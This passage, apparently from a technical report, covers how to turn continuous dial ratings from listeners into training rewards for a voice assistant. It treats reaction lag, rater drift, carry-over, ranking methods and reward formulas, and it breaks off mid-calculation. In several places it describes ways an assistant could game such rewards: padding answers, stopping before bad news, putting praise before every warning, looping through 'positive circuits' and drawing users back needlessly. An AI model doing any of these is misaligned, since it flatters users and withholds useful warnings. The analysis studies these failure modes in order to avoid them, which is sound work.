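Mariooryad and Busso tested shifts of one, two and three seconds by training emotion-recognition software on the corrected ratings. When the software sorted speaking turns into two levels of valence using the speaker's face, its accuracy was 67.5% with no shift, 68.5% with a one-second shift, 72.4% with two seconds and 70.2% with three. Accuracy rose less when the software used the speaker's voice, from 66.4% to at most 68.1%.

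To avoid guessing $\tau$, the developer can estimate it from data. Mariooryad and Busso did this by choosing the shift at which the ratings and the speaker's facial movements had the most mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells us about another:

$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_\tau\, I(E; X_\tau)$$

Here $E$ is the series of facial movements and $X_\tau$ is the series of ratings moved back by $\tau$ seconds. If both follow a normal distribution, the mutual information is

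$$I(E;X_\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det\Sigma_E\,\det\Sigma_X}{\det\Sigma}$$

where $\Sigma_E$ and $\Sigma_X$ describe how the values within each series vary together, and $\Sigma$ describes how all of them do. With a single facial measurement this reduces to $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two series. In that case the method simply picks the shift that gives the strongest correlation, positive or negative.

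The researchers tried every shift from 0 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.04 seconds. For valence, the estimate was 4.08 seconds, reasonably close to the 3.45 they had found by hand. Separate estimates for eight raters ranged from 1.4 to 10.9 seconds. However, the more careful estimate didn't clearly improve the results. In the test with faces and two levels of valence, accuracy was 70.8% with the estimated shift and 72.4% with a simple two-second shift.

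The method would also be harder to apply to an assistant. It needs a measurable feature of the material people are reacting to, and the results depend on which feature is chosen. When Mariooryad and Busso used the loudness and pitch of the voice instead of the face, the mutual information was much lower and the estimates were inconsistent. An assistant has no face, so the developer would need to extract a feature from the words, such as whether each sentence contains bad news. If users didn't care about that feature, the estimated lag could be meaningless.

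### Spreading credit over several moments

Since the lag varies, a developer can divide each reading among several possible causes instead of choosing one. Knox and Stone did this in TAMER. They began with a probability density $f$, which describes how likely each length of delay is. If a step of the agent's behaviour began $t_i$ seconds before the feedback and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, the step's share of the credit is

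$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

In one of Knox and Stone's experiments, people trained a simulated car that had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, much too fast for anyone to judge single actions. The researchers treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a key press came just as a step ended, that step got no credit, the one before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each.

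The agent then compared the feedback $h$ with what its model of the trainer predicted for all these steps together:

$$\delta = h - \sum_i c_i\,\hat H(s_i, a_i)$$

The predicted feedback for taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ is $\hat H(s_i,a_i)$, and the agent adjusted its model to reduce the error $\delta$. Identifying which step earned the feedback takes many key presses after different combinations of steps, because a single press could apply to any of several recent steps. An assistant's reward model could use the same approach on sentences. If warnings sometimes follow praise and sometimes follow a neutral explanation, the model can gradually estimate how much of a late dip is due to the warning.

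The result depends on using a sensible $f$. Knox and Stone also give the example of a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that here puts most of the credit within about the last second. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) used the same curve 15 years later. That curve would be badly wrong for a dial, because all the words spoken 3.45 seconds or more before a reading would together get less than a thousandth of the credit. With a gamma distribution that matches the lags in Mariooryad and Busso's data, the reading at second 25 would give about 80% of its credit to the first five seconds of the warning and the rest to the end of the praise.

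The short gamma curve can fail in games too. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, report that Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a neural network, performed well on an Atari bowling game when it treated all delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds as equally likely, and far worse with the gamma curve. They write that which distribution works best is largely unexplored.

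MacGlashan and colleagues used eligibility traces, a different way of spreading credit. Despite the name, an eligibility trace has nothing to do with a dial's trace. It is a running record of the policy's recent choices in which older choices gradually count for less:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f_{t+1}\, e$$

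The first step multiplies everything in the record $e$ by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, then adds the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ for the choice made $d$ steps ago. This gradient is the change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ that would make that choice more likely. The second step moves the parameters in the direction of the whole record, by an amount that depends on the feedback $f_{t+1}$ and a learning rate $\alpha$. Negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction.

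Their robot chose an action every 0.033 seconds, and they set $d$ to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. For feedback of +1 or −1 they set $\lambda$ to 0.95, so a choice lost half its weight in a little under half a second. For feedback of +4 they set it to 0.9999, so losing half the weight took almost four minutes. The trainer could therefore reward either the last moment or a long sequence of behaviour. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the trainer was a member of the research team.

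For a voice assistant, the steps could be words, with $d$ at about nine. The word nine places before the reading would then get the most weight, and earlier words would get progressively less. More recent words would get none, which is a mistake whenever the user reacts quickly.

### Letting the delay depend on what was said

A shift that is right on average will be too long for a joke and too short for a difficult sentence. Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, built a neural network that learns different delays for different kinds of speech. In simplified form, its prediction of the rating at time $t$ is

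$$\hat y(t) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m(t)\,F_m(t-\tau_m)$$

Each of the $M$ components makes a prediction $F_m$ from the sound of the speech and delays it by its own learned amount $\tau_m$. The weights $w_m(t)$ add up to 1 and depend on the sound, so one component can have the most weight during laughter and another during a quiet explanation.

When the researchers allowed only one delay, that delay was usually between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. But a single delay wasn't enough for good predictions, and valence needed at least 16 components. Allowing delays of up to 7.5 seconds improved predictions in one of their two collections of recordings. During laughter, allowing delays longer than 1.5 seconds made valence predictions worse, presumably because people recognize a laugh quickly.

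The full network also beat the team's earlier one, which had no explicit delays. The agreement score for valence predictions, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.42 to 0.48 in one collection and from 0.34 to 0.43 in the other. Other differences between the networks could explain some of the improvement.

More flexible corrections risk making ratings easier to predict without linking them to their true causes. Alisamir, Ringeval and Portet (2022), in *Dynamic Time-Alignment of Dimensional Annotations of Emotion Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained one network to adjust the timing and values of the ratings and another to predict the adjusted ratings from the sound. The adjustment raised the correlation between valence ratings and a basic feature of the sound from 0.07 to 0.28. However, they had trained the first network partly to make the ratings predictable from sound, so the higher correlation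 doesn't show that it found the true causes.

Agreement between raters is a better check, because a correct alignment should bring their reactions closer together. For valence, agreement rose in the German and Chinese recordings, stayed the same in the French ones and fell in the Hungarian ones. A reward model that adjusts the timing of its own training data could run into the same problem. It might attach a dip in approval to the sentence that makes the dip easiest to predict, even if the user was reacting to another one.

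A sensible first attempt is probably to shift the readings earlier by a fixed two to four seconds and assign them to whole sentences. The developer can check the length of the shift by playing users a few answers that each contain one obvious surprise and seeing when the dial moves.

### Readings that no shift can repair

Users sometimes react to what they expect the assistant to say next. If the assistant follows praise with "However, there are two problems", the user may turn the dial down before hearing either problem. Moving this reading back by 3.45 seconds would attribute it to the praise. TAMER's formula can't assign it correctly either, because it only considers events that have already happened. Over many conversations, the reward model might learn that users dislike the word "however", and the assistant might stop announcing bad news clearly.

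Emotion ratings seem to come before the speech they rate only uncommonly. When Khorram and colleagues started their network with negative delays, meaning that ratings came before the speech, training tended to make the delays positive. But those raters were following conversations between strangers, while an assistant's user often knows what kind of objection is coming.

Other reactions aren't caused by any single sentence. The café user may calmly accept the figure for rent and then the figure for breaking even. The dial drops only when they put the two together, perhaps ten seconds later, while the assistant is talking about something else. When it drops depends mostly on how fast the user thinks.

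Knox and Stone assume that each piece of feedback is about one action. They accept that this will sometimes be wrong, but expect little harm because the credit is spread over recent actions. That expectation is reasonable for a car that acts several times a second, but much less so for an argument that takes 20 seconds to make. In a later paper, Knox, Stone and Breazeal add that trainers take long-term consequences into account, so their feedback is a full judgement that arrives only slightly late, but a user halfway through the assistant's argument can't give a full judgement yet.

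A long eligibility trace could spread the blame over the whole argument, but someone has to decide when to use it. MacGlashan and colleagues' trainer did so by choosing +4 instead of +1. A user with an ordinary dial can't signal that choice, and may turn the dial down the same way whether they dislike the last sentence or have stopped believing what the assistant said over the last half minute.

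## Does a given dial position keep the same meaning?

Once a developer has matched a reading to the right sentence, they still have to know what the reading means. Suppose the café user's dial stands at +0.4 at second 10 and at +0.4 again at second 50. The two readings could represent different degrees of approval for several reasons:

- The user may not have touched the dial since second 10.
- Their standard may have drifted, so that it now takes a better answer to earn +0.4.
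- The passage just before second 50 may have coloured their view of the current one, an effect called carry-over.
- If the second reading comes from another user, that person may use a different part of the scale.

The most promising correction is to compare readings taken close together. It deals well with drift but does little about carry-over.

### A dial left where it was

Maier, drawing on work with a colleague, Faas, points out that an attentive user may react without moving the dial, so a still dial doesn't always mean that the user is content or has forgotten it. The user has to combine good and bad impressions into a single setting, and if they like the tone of a sentence but not its content, the two may cancel out.

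A similar problem arose with buttons when fishermen rated a sealing film for Baggaley. The device kept recording "good" until they chose another button. The researchers had told them they didn't need to press it again, but they pressed it repeatedly anyway. Baggaley concluded that they wanted to mark moments they liked, and that the rest of the time, which the device also recorded as approval, they were either indifferent or unwilling to criticize.

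The starting position can also make readings ambiguous. Quirk's, a market-research magazine, describes an insurance survey in which more answers were missing when the slider started in the middle or at the right-hand end. Some satisfied customers may have left the handle alone because it was already at the answer they wanted. Dial researchers usually start everyone at the midpoint, so a user who never touches the dial produces the same reading as one who feels neutral.

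Software can easily fix part of this by recording when the user last moved the dial and treating long periods without movement as missing data. This would discard some valid readings from users who left the dial still because they were content, but that seems better than training on readings from people who weren't rating.

### Where people put the neutral point

Much of the evidence on whether people use a scale the same way comes from phone surveys. For *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Cloos, Siepe and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,761 Norwegian adults to rate their mood on sliders four times a day for 30 days. In a final survey, 2,718 of them marked the point that meant "feeling neutral". On a slider from −50 (very bad) to +50 (very good), 89% chose a position within five points of the middle. On a happiness slider from 0 to 100, 82%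 did.

For the rest, the neutral point correlated at 0.71 to 0.73 with the person's average over the month. Some people apparently treat their usual mood as neutral, wherever it falls on the scale.

Participants also used the scale consistently over time. Before and after the 30 days, they rated how happy or sad they and other people would feel in imagined situations, such as losing a wallet. The median change was between 0 and 5 points out of 100. This is encouraging, but participants did not have to listen to anything while rating.

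The results complicate the usual correction, which is to subtract each user's average. Subtracting an average of +0.3 is right for a user whose neutral point is +0.3. But most people's neutral point is in the middle of the dial, so an average of +0.3 means they were mostly pleased, and subtracting it makes their approval look like indifference. A developer could ask each user once where neutral is, and shift the readings only for those who don't put it in the middle.

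### Drift within a session

People who use a scale consistently from month to month may still change their standard within an hour. Baggaley cites a study by Fenwick and Rice in which viewers almost always rated an advertisement higher when it came at the start of a test sequence than when it came later. The cause could be a drifting standard, boredom or carry-over from the other advertisements, and we can't tell which from this result alone.

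Baggaley also describes what psychologists call series and time-order effects. A brief lapse in a popular programme may get a higher rating than it would on its own, while a decent segment after several bad ones may get a lower one. Sometimes a reading also records a change, as when a viewer moves from "very poor" to "fairly good" to show that the programme has improved enormously. Baggaley considered dials more prone to error than labelled buttons, whose meanings are fixed. Mitchell points out that supporters of CNN's debate graphs cite this paper as evidence that the method is reliable.

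In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for drift in live ratings from 50 people who watched software agents learn three games. They suspected that raters reward an agent for wandering early on, because it is exploring, but later penalize the same behaviour because they expect it to head for the goal. They took a sample of short clips and matched each with the most similar-looking clip at least 100 time steps away. The two clips' ratings often differed sharply, although the pattern was less clear in bowling, where the scene changes little.

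This shows that the ratings were inconsistent, but careless slips or varying reaction times could also give similar clips different ratings. Better evidence for drift would be a gap between ratings that grows with the time between clips.

### Carry-over in a million ratings

Affective priming is the effect of one emotional impression on the next. Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues looked for it in 890,851 ratings of English podcast clips and 147,949 ratings of Mandarin ones (*Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*, 2025). Raters scored each clip's valence from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), along with how active and how dominant the speaker sounded. The clips came in random order, so consecutive clips were usually unrelated.

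The analysis worked as follows:

1. For each rating, the researchers looked up the same person's ratings from the previous two minutes. They needed at least three.
2. They called this run low if every score in it was 1 or 2, neutral if every score was 3 to 5, and high if every score was 6 or 7.
3. They subtracted the average score that other people gave the same clip. If one rater chose 2 and the others averaged 5, the difference was −3.
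4. They averaged these differences for each kind of run.

After a low run, people rated the next clip lower than others did, and after a high run they rated it higher. After a neutral run there was almost no difference. The pattern held in both languages and for all three qualities, and varying the two minutes between one and three made little difference. For example, someone whose last three valence scores were 1, 1 and 2 scored the next clip about 0.69 points below the others' average. That would be about 0.23 on the café user's dial, which is large compared with readings of +0.4 and −0.3.

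Uniformly extreme runs were rare, however. In English, 616 valence ratings followed a low run and 3,492 a high one, compared with 62,740 after a neutral run. In Mandarin, only 83 followed a low run and 38 a high one, so the replication provides little evidence about valence in particular.

A more serious weakness is that the method compares each rating with other people's ratings and never with the rater's own usual level. Someone who gives nearly everything a 6 or 7 will usually have just given a run of high ratings, and will also rate the next clip above average. This would be counted as priming even if no clip had affected their view of another. Some carry-over is still likely, because earlier experiments with words and pictures found that a clearly emotional item shifts people's judgement of an ambiguous one towards it. But the 0.69 probably also includes differences in how people use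 the scale. Subtracting each rater's usual deviation from the other raters would help separate these differences from carry-over.

### Why prediction accuracy doesn't expose the bias

Martinez-Lucas and colleagues then tested how these biases affect models trained on the ratings. They estimated each clip's bias from the scores its raters had given just beforehand, then selected the 20% of clips with the most negative bias, the 20% with the most positive, and two groups with little bias. They sampled the groups to give them a similar mix of emotions, trained a separate speech model on each group, and tested each model on the full set of test clips. They also trained a model on all the data and tested how well it predicted each group's labels.

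The table gives the results for valence. Rater agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The other two columns show how closely predictions matched labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Clips | Agreement between raters | Trained on this group, tested on all clips | Trained on all clips, tested on this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most negative bias | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
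| Most positive bias | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Middle fifth | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Bias within 0.02 of zero | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The labels that raters agreed on least were the easiest to predict, and they also tended to produce better models. Some of the differences in the third column are too small to trust, since the standard deviation between training runs was 0.03 to 0.08. But the same tendency appeared for the other two qualities.

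The researchers don't fully know why. Their tests contradicted their suspicion that models are more certain about extreme emotions. The groups could also differ in ways other than bias, since many of the low-bias ratings came from the start of a session. The most biased fifths apparently begin at a bias of only about a tenth of a point.

The results show that a developer can't find the bias by checking how well a reward model predicts readings it hasn't seen. Those readings come from people with the same habits, so a model that has learned those habits will score well. The results therefore don't show that biased labels are good for a model, and a developer who chose training data by this score could end up with the labels that raters agreed on least.

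Martinez-Lucas and colleagues cite another case in which higher prediction accuracy did not mean better ratings. Jaiswal and colleagues had people rate the sentences of a conversation either in their original order or shuffled. Ratings made in the original order were closer to what the speakers said they had felt, but software predicted the shuffled ratings more accurately.

An assistant's reward model could make the problem worse. The speech models received one clip at a time, without the clips the rater had heard before it. A reward model receives the whole answer, so it can learn that a warning gets a better reading right after praise. This would improve its predictions, and the assistant could then learn to put praise before every warning.

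### Comparing nearby moments

We can write a reading, after correcting for reaction lag, as

$$x(t) = r(t) + b(t) + e(t)$$

where $r(t)$ is the user's true reaction, $b(t)$ is an offset that moves slowly, and $e(t)$ is momentary error. The offset includes the user's personal neutral point and any drift in their standard. If we subtract the reading at one moment from the reading at another, we get

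$$x(t_2)-x(t_1) = [r(t_2)-r(t_1)] + [b(t_2)-b(t_1)] + [e(t_2)-e(t_1)]$$

Subtracting one dial reading from another removes a constant offset, and nearly removes a drifting one if the two moments are close together. For example, if a user becomes more demanding over a ten-minute conversation and the offset falls steadily by 0.3, it changes by 0.005 between two sentences ten seconds apart, but by the full 0.3 between the first sentence and the last.

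A drawback of subtracting one reading from another is that the difference contains the errors of both. If those errors are independent and equally large, the error in the difference has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a single reading's error. The difference also leaves out the overall level of approval, as does a choice between two answers.

Carry-over doesn't cancel, because it changes with whatever came just before. If passage $n$ gets a reading of

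$$x_n = r_n + b + \kappa\, r_{n-1}$$

then $\kappa$ is the share of the previous reaction that carries over. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.3, the offset $b$ is zero, and the user's true reaction to the rent warning is −0.4. After praise they felt +0.5 about, the warning gets −0.25. After a neutral explanation it gets −0.40, and after other bad news they felt −0.5 about, it gets −0.55.

In the last case, comparing neighbouring readings gives the wrong answer. If the other bad news came first and so got its true −0.5, the rent warning looks worse, although the user minded the warning less.

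Martinez-Lucas and colleagues recommend collecting many ratings of each clip in varied orders, so that the effects of the preceding clips average out. A developer can't shuffle the sentences of an argument in the same way, but can sometimes vary whether the praise or the warning comes first. Carry-over isn't always error, though. Someone who has just heard good news may really mind the rent less, and then the reading accurately records their approval, even though the same warning could get a different reading in another context.

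### The case for treating ratings as rankings

Georgios Yannakakis, who studies emotion in games, and his colleagues argue that people find it easier to compare two emotional experiences than to give each a number. As Martinez-Lucas and colleagues summarize the argument, raters always judge against an anchor. If nobody provides one, they use whatever they rated last, so it is better to give everyone an explicit anchor by asking, for example, which of two items is happier.

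In *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023), Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, including Yannakakis, apply the same reasoning to traces. They argue that researchers should check whether people's traces rise and fall together and ignore whether they sit at the same height. Their tool, RankTrace, has no fixed scale. Raters scroll a mouse wheel up or down without limit while watching their own trace grow on the screen, so they can always show further improvement. On an ordinary dial, someone already at the maximum of +1 can't.

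Rankings are also unaffected by how widely people turn the dial. If one user's reading is $g\,r(t) + b$, where $g$ is a positive number that stretches or shrinks their reactions, $g$ changes the size of the difference between two of their readings but not which one is higher.

Barthet and colleagues put people on a common scale by rescaling each trace to run from 0 to 1. This would be risky for an assistant, because a user who was briefly and mildly bored and one who was appalled would both get a 0. Accidentally turning the dial to one end would also compress the rest of the trace into a narrow range. Keeping only the direction of each difference avoids this compression but discards how much the user cared.

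### How Pref-GUIDE turns readings into rankings

Pref-GUIDE, Ji and Chen's method, combines rankings with comparisons between nearby moments. It builds on GUIDE, an earlier method whose reward model predicts the ratings themselves, and it uses the same 50 people's ratings. The version for a single rater works like this:

1. Take ten consecutive readings, which cover five seconds of play. Each belongs to a short clip of the agent's behaviour.
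2. Compare every clip in this window with every other, which gives 45 pairs.
3. If two readings differ by less than 5% of the scale, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1, label the pair 0.5, meaning no preference. Otherwise label it 1 if the first clip has the higher reading and 0 if the second does.
4. Move the window forward by one reading and repeat.
5. Fit a reward model to the pairs with the same formula that RLHF uses for choices between answers.

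For a pair with label $y$, fitting reduces the loss

$$-\,y\log P - (1-y)\log(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the model's probability that the first clip is better. A label of 0.5 pushes the model towards giving both clips the same score. Ten minutes of ratings contain 1,200 readings and produce about 10,750 different pairs, but the pairs reuse the same readings, so they hold no more information than the original 1,200.

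The second version adds voting. For each pair of clips, each person's reward model votes 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second or 0.5 for no difference. The average of the 50 votes becomes the label for training a final reward model. With 30 votes for the first clip, 10 for the second and 10 for no difference, the label is 0.7. The models can vote on clips their raters never saw, which could be useful for an assistant because its users rarely see the same answer.

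Ji and Chen tested both versions on bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. People rated the agents for five minutes in bowling and ten in the other games. The agents then trained without raters for another 15 or 50 minutes, using the learned reward models. Ji and Chen reported results for all 50 raters and for the 15 with the best scores on cognitive tests, whose feedback had worked better in the past.

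With the top 15 raters, the single-rater version beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure hunt, so converting ratings into rankings doesn't make up for poor ratings. Voting gave the best results in both groups. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also beat an expert-designed reward based on distances and the area explored.

Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the five-second window and compared readings from the whole session. This is better evidence of drift than the similar-looking clips because it suggests that readings taken close together are more comparable. Performance also dropped without the no-preference range. In bowling, training one reward model on everyone's data worked better than voting, but it worked worse in the other two games.

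Ji and Chen acknowledge that they used the same window and no-preference range for everyone, and suggest setting them for each person in a warm-up phase. They also note that a separate model for each rater could become expensive if the models were large, as an assistant's reward model would be. The method changes only the training after people stop rating. While people were still rating, the agents learned from the raw readings, including any drift.

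### From game clips to sentences

A five-second window is too short for an assistant. A 15-word sentence takes about six seconds to say, so most pairs would compare two parts of the same sentence. Variation in reaction lag could easily put those parts in the wrong order. A 20-second window would allow comparisons between neighbouring sentences. With the drift in the earlier example, the offset would change by at most 0.01 in that time.

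Users may also forget about the dial. If a user leaves it alone, every pair in the window gets a label of 0.5, and the reward model learns that the user liked all the sentences equally. The developer would need to drop these windows before training.

The hardest problem is choosing what to compare. An agent in a treasure hunt can often either explore or stand still, so it helps to know which one people prefer. In the café answer, a window that spans the praise and the warning would mostly show that the user prefers praise. But a good answer needs both, so the assistant shouldn't choose between them. The developer needs to know which of two ways of giving the warning is better, but those readings would normally come from different users with different offsets.

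One solution is to give randomly chosen users different versions of the warning after an identical opening, and compare how far the dial falls. Suppose one user's dial falls from +0.5 during the opening to −0.3 during a blunt warning, and another's falls from +0.1 to −0.4 during a warning that includes a way to cut the rent. The blunt version has the higher final reading but the larger fall, 0.8 compared with 0.5. Subtracting each user's earlier reading removes most of their offset. Carry-over should also average out over many users, because both groups heard the same opening. However, the developer would have to run planned experiments rather than rely on ordinary conversations.

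## How should a stream of approval be turned into a reward?

Even if every reading arrived on time and kept its meaning, the developer would still need to turn the café answer's 60 readings into a reward. The obvious options are to add the readings up, average them, or add up their changes, but each would reward the assistant for something the developer didn't intend. The right choice also depends on what people mean when they turn the dial. In experiments where people trained agents in simple games, they mostly seem to have meant their feedback as a comment on the behaviour, not as a reward for the agent to accumulate.

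### Sums, averages and changes

Call the readings $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ and the dial's starting position $x_0$. The three conversions are

$$\text{sum}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t,\qquad \text{average}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t,\qquad \text{changes}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-x_{t-1})=x_T-x_0$$

Training on the sum of the dial readings rewards length. If a user holds the dial at +0.6, a 20-second answer earns 12 and a 60-second answer earns 36, so an assistant can triple its reward by taking three times as long to say the same thing. When the dial is below zero, the incentive reverses because each extra second lowers the reward.

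The sum therefore depends heavily on where a user puts the neutral point. The whole café answer averages +0.1 and totals 6, while its first 20 seconds alone total 8, so the short version gets the higher reward. If another user had the same reactions but set the dial 0.2 higher throughout, the totals would be 18 and 12, and the long version would get the higher reward.

Averaging removes the reward for length, but it rewards stopping after a high point. By second 20, the café answer has averaged +0.4. The user likes the weekend stall, but their rating of +0.2 would lower that average, so the assistant would get a higher reward by stopping before it mentions the stall.

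When we add up the changes, every reading between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this telescoping. If the dial starts at 0, the café answer's changes are +0.4, −0.7 and +0.5, for a total of +0.2. The total would be the same whether the user loved the middle or hated it. This has some appeal, because the assistant isn't penalized for bad news if the user's approval recovers by the end, but it also isn't penalized for bad advice followed by a compliment. A single rating at the end would have given the developer much the same number.

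The table compares five versions of the answer. It assumes the user holds the dial at +0.4 during praise, −0.3 during the warning and +0.2 during the stall, wherever each appears.

| Version | Sum | Average | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, warning, stall (60 s) | 6 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Warning, stall, praise (60 s) | 6 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Praise, stall (40 s) | 12 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| Praise only (20 s) | 8 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
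| Praise stretched out (60 s) | 24 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The original answer ranks last or ties for last in every column, and stretched-out praise ranks first or ties for first. A more sophisticated formula wouldn't help much, because the user's readings were lowest during the warning.

### Using the dial only to share out a reward

Telescoping can also be useful. An assistant writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) divided that score among the tokens according to how much weight the reward model had put on each, and training became faster and more stable.

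They justify this with a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. Suppose we give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the learner an extra

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count, and is 1 if they count in full. The extra payments telescope, so they don't change which policy is best.

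A developer could use the predicted dial reading for the answer so far as the potential, and set it to zero once the answer is over. The café answer would then receive +0.4, −0.7 and +0.5 along the way and −0.2 at the end, which sum to zero. A separate score, such as a hindsight rating, would determine which answer was best, so the dial couldn't make a flattering answer the best one. The dial could affect only how quickly the assistant learned to give the best answer. It might even slow the learning down, since the warning would reduce the reward immediately and its benefit would come only at the end.

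### How far ahead to look

A developer who does use the readings themselves as rewards has to decide how much the assistant should care about later ones. The usual objective is

$$G_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\cdots$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0$ the learner considers only the next reward, and with $\gamma=1$ it counts all future rewards equally.

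TAMER, the two-key training method from the discussion of delay, uses $\gamma=0$. It learns to predict the feedback a trainer would give to each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. This is sensible if the trainer has already thought about the consequences. For example, someone who presses "good" when a robot turns towards the door has already considered where the turn will lead.

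The café user can't do this because they don't know where the answer is going. At second 20, an assistant trained this way would compare the predicted readings for its possible next sentences, about +0.4 for more praise and −0.3 for the rent figures, and continue with the praise.

Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that earlier agents trained on human reward all looked less far ahead than is normal. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Researchers who program a reward themselves rarely set it below 0.9, while those who got the reward from people often used values such as 0.7 and 0.75. One team used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% as much as an immediate one.

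### Positive circuits

Knox and Stone begin their explanation with the fact that people praise more than they criticize. In earlier experiments with Tetris and a simulated car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than criticism.

Now suppose an agent has to reach a goal, and the task ends when it gets there. If it can walk in a circle and collect more praise than blame each time round, it can earn reward forever, whereas reaching the goal would end its income. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. With $\gamma=0.99$, a circuit that earns 0.5 per step is worth

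$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^t\times 0.5=50$$

An agent one step from the goal would therefore need more than 50 points for finishing. Few trainers would think to give that much when each key press is worth one point.

They tested this with online workers who trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, using one key for reward and another for punishment. They randomly assigned each worker an agent with a $\gamma$ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Agents with a higher $\gamma$, which looked further ahead, reached the water less often. After training, the feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit, including the feedback of half of those who had mostly punished. For each value of $\gamma$, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any agent that did.

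The researchers also took reward models from 19 people who had trained the simulated car and had new agents maximize each model's predictions. With $\gamma=1$, all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible performance, although each collected more predicted reward than with $\gamma=0$. They did well for a while before their performance collapsed, so a short trial could have missed the problem.

The same thing could happen in a conversation whenever an assistant can keep earning approval without finishing, even though conversations never return to exactly the same point. It could discuss names for the café, then the menu, then the colour of the walls, and never get to the rent. Developers can avoid this by treating each answer as a single decision, as much work on RLHF does, but the assistant then learns nothing about how one answer affects the rest of the conversation.

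Knox and Stone also fixed the problem in their maze by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the water and letting it keep counting rewards, so that finishing led to more praise instead of ending it. With 107 trainers, success was about equally common at every $\gamma$ below 1. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with $\gamma=0.99$ found another way to the water, compared with one agent each at 0.9 and 1 and none at lower values. The agents that looked ahead had apparently learned something about where the goal was, while most of the others had learned only which moves earned praise.

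The remedy worked because the agent could re-evaluate all 30 squares many times a second. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that concentrated on nearby squares, as many algorithms for larger problems do, the median agent needed 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, up from 70. They suspect that the agents kept returning to places where they had already received praise. An assistant can't evaluate every possible conversation. If its developer also counted approval from the user's next visit, the assistant would have a reason to bring the user back, whether or not they needed help.

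### Approval as a message

Trainers may create positive circuits because they expect the agent to understand what they mean. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) by asking people to teach a virtual dog to walk along a garden path to a house. People rated each move on a continuous slider from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats).

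In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 isolated moves. For 36 of these people, the ratings contained a loop of moves that a reward-seeking learner would repeat to collect more reward. Although the slider was continuous, 79% of ratings were at or very near one of its five labelled points, so a dial with labels may give the developer less detail than it seems to.

People also differed in what they rated. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. An assistant's users could differ in the same way, with some rating whether a sentence helps and others rating whether they like the subject.

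A second experiment used a dog that improved over several days and then performed perfectly for a week. Praise for each correct step along the path fell by about 0.05 a day but still averaged 0.43 on the day after that week.

In the third set of experiments, people trained software that really learned from them. Some learners tried to maximize the feedback. Others treated it as evidence about what the teacher wanted, using Bayes' rule:

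$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\;\propto\;P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the behaviour the teacher might have in mind, $h$ is everything that has happened so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. People could teach every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as evidence consistently went into the house. The others tended to stay on the path and collect treats. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people reduced their praise to discourage this.

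This matters for the rent warning. If a reading is a payment, −0.3 is a loss whatever the reason for it. If it is evidence, its meaning depends on what a user who wanted the warning would have done. As an illustration, suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the user wants to hear about financial risks. Half of users who want such warnings turn the dial down when they hear one, and so do 90% of users who don't want them. After the dial falls, the probability that this user wants the warning is

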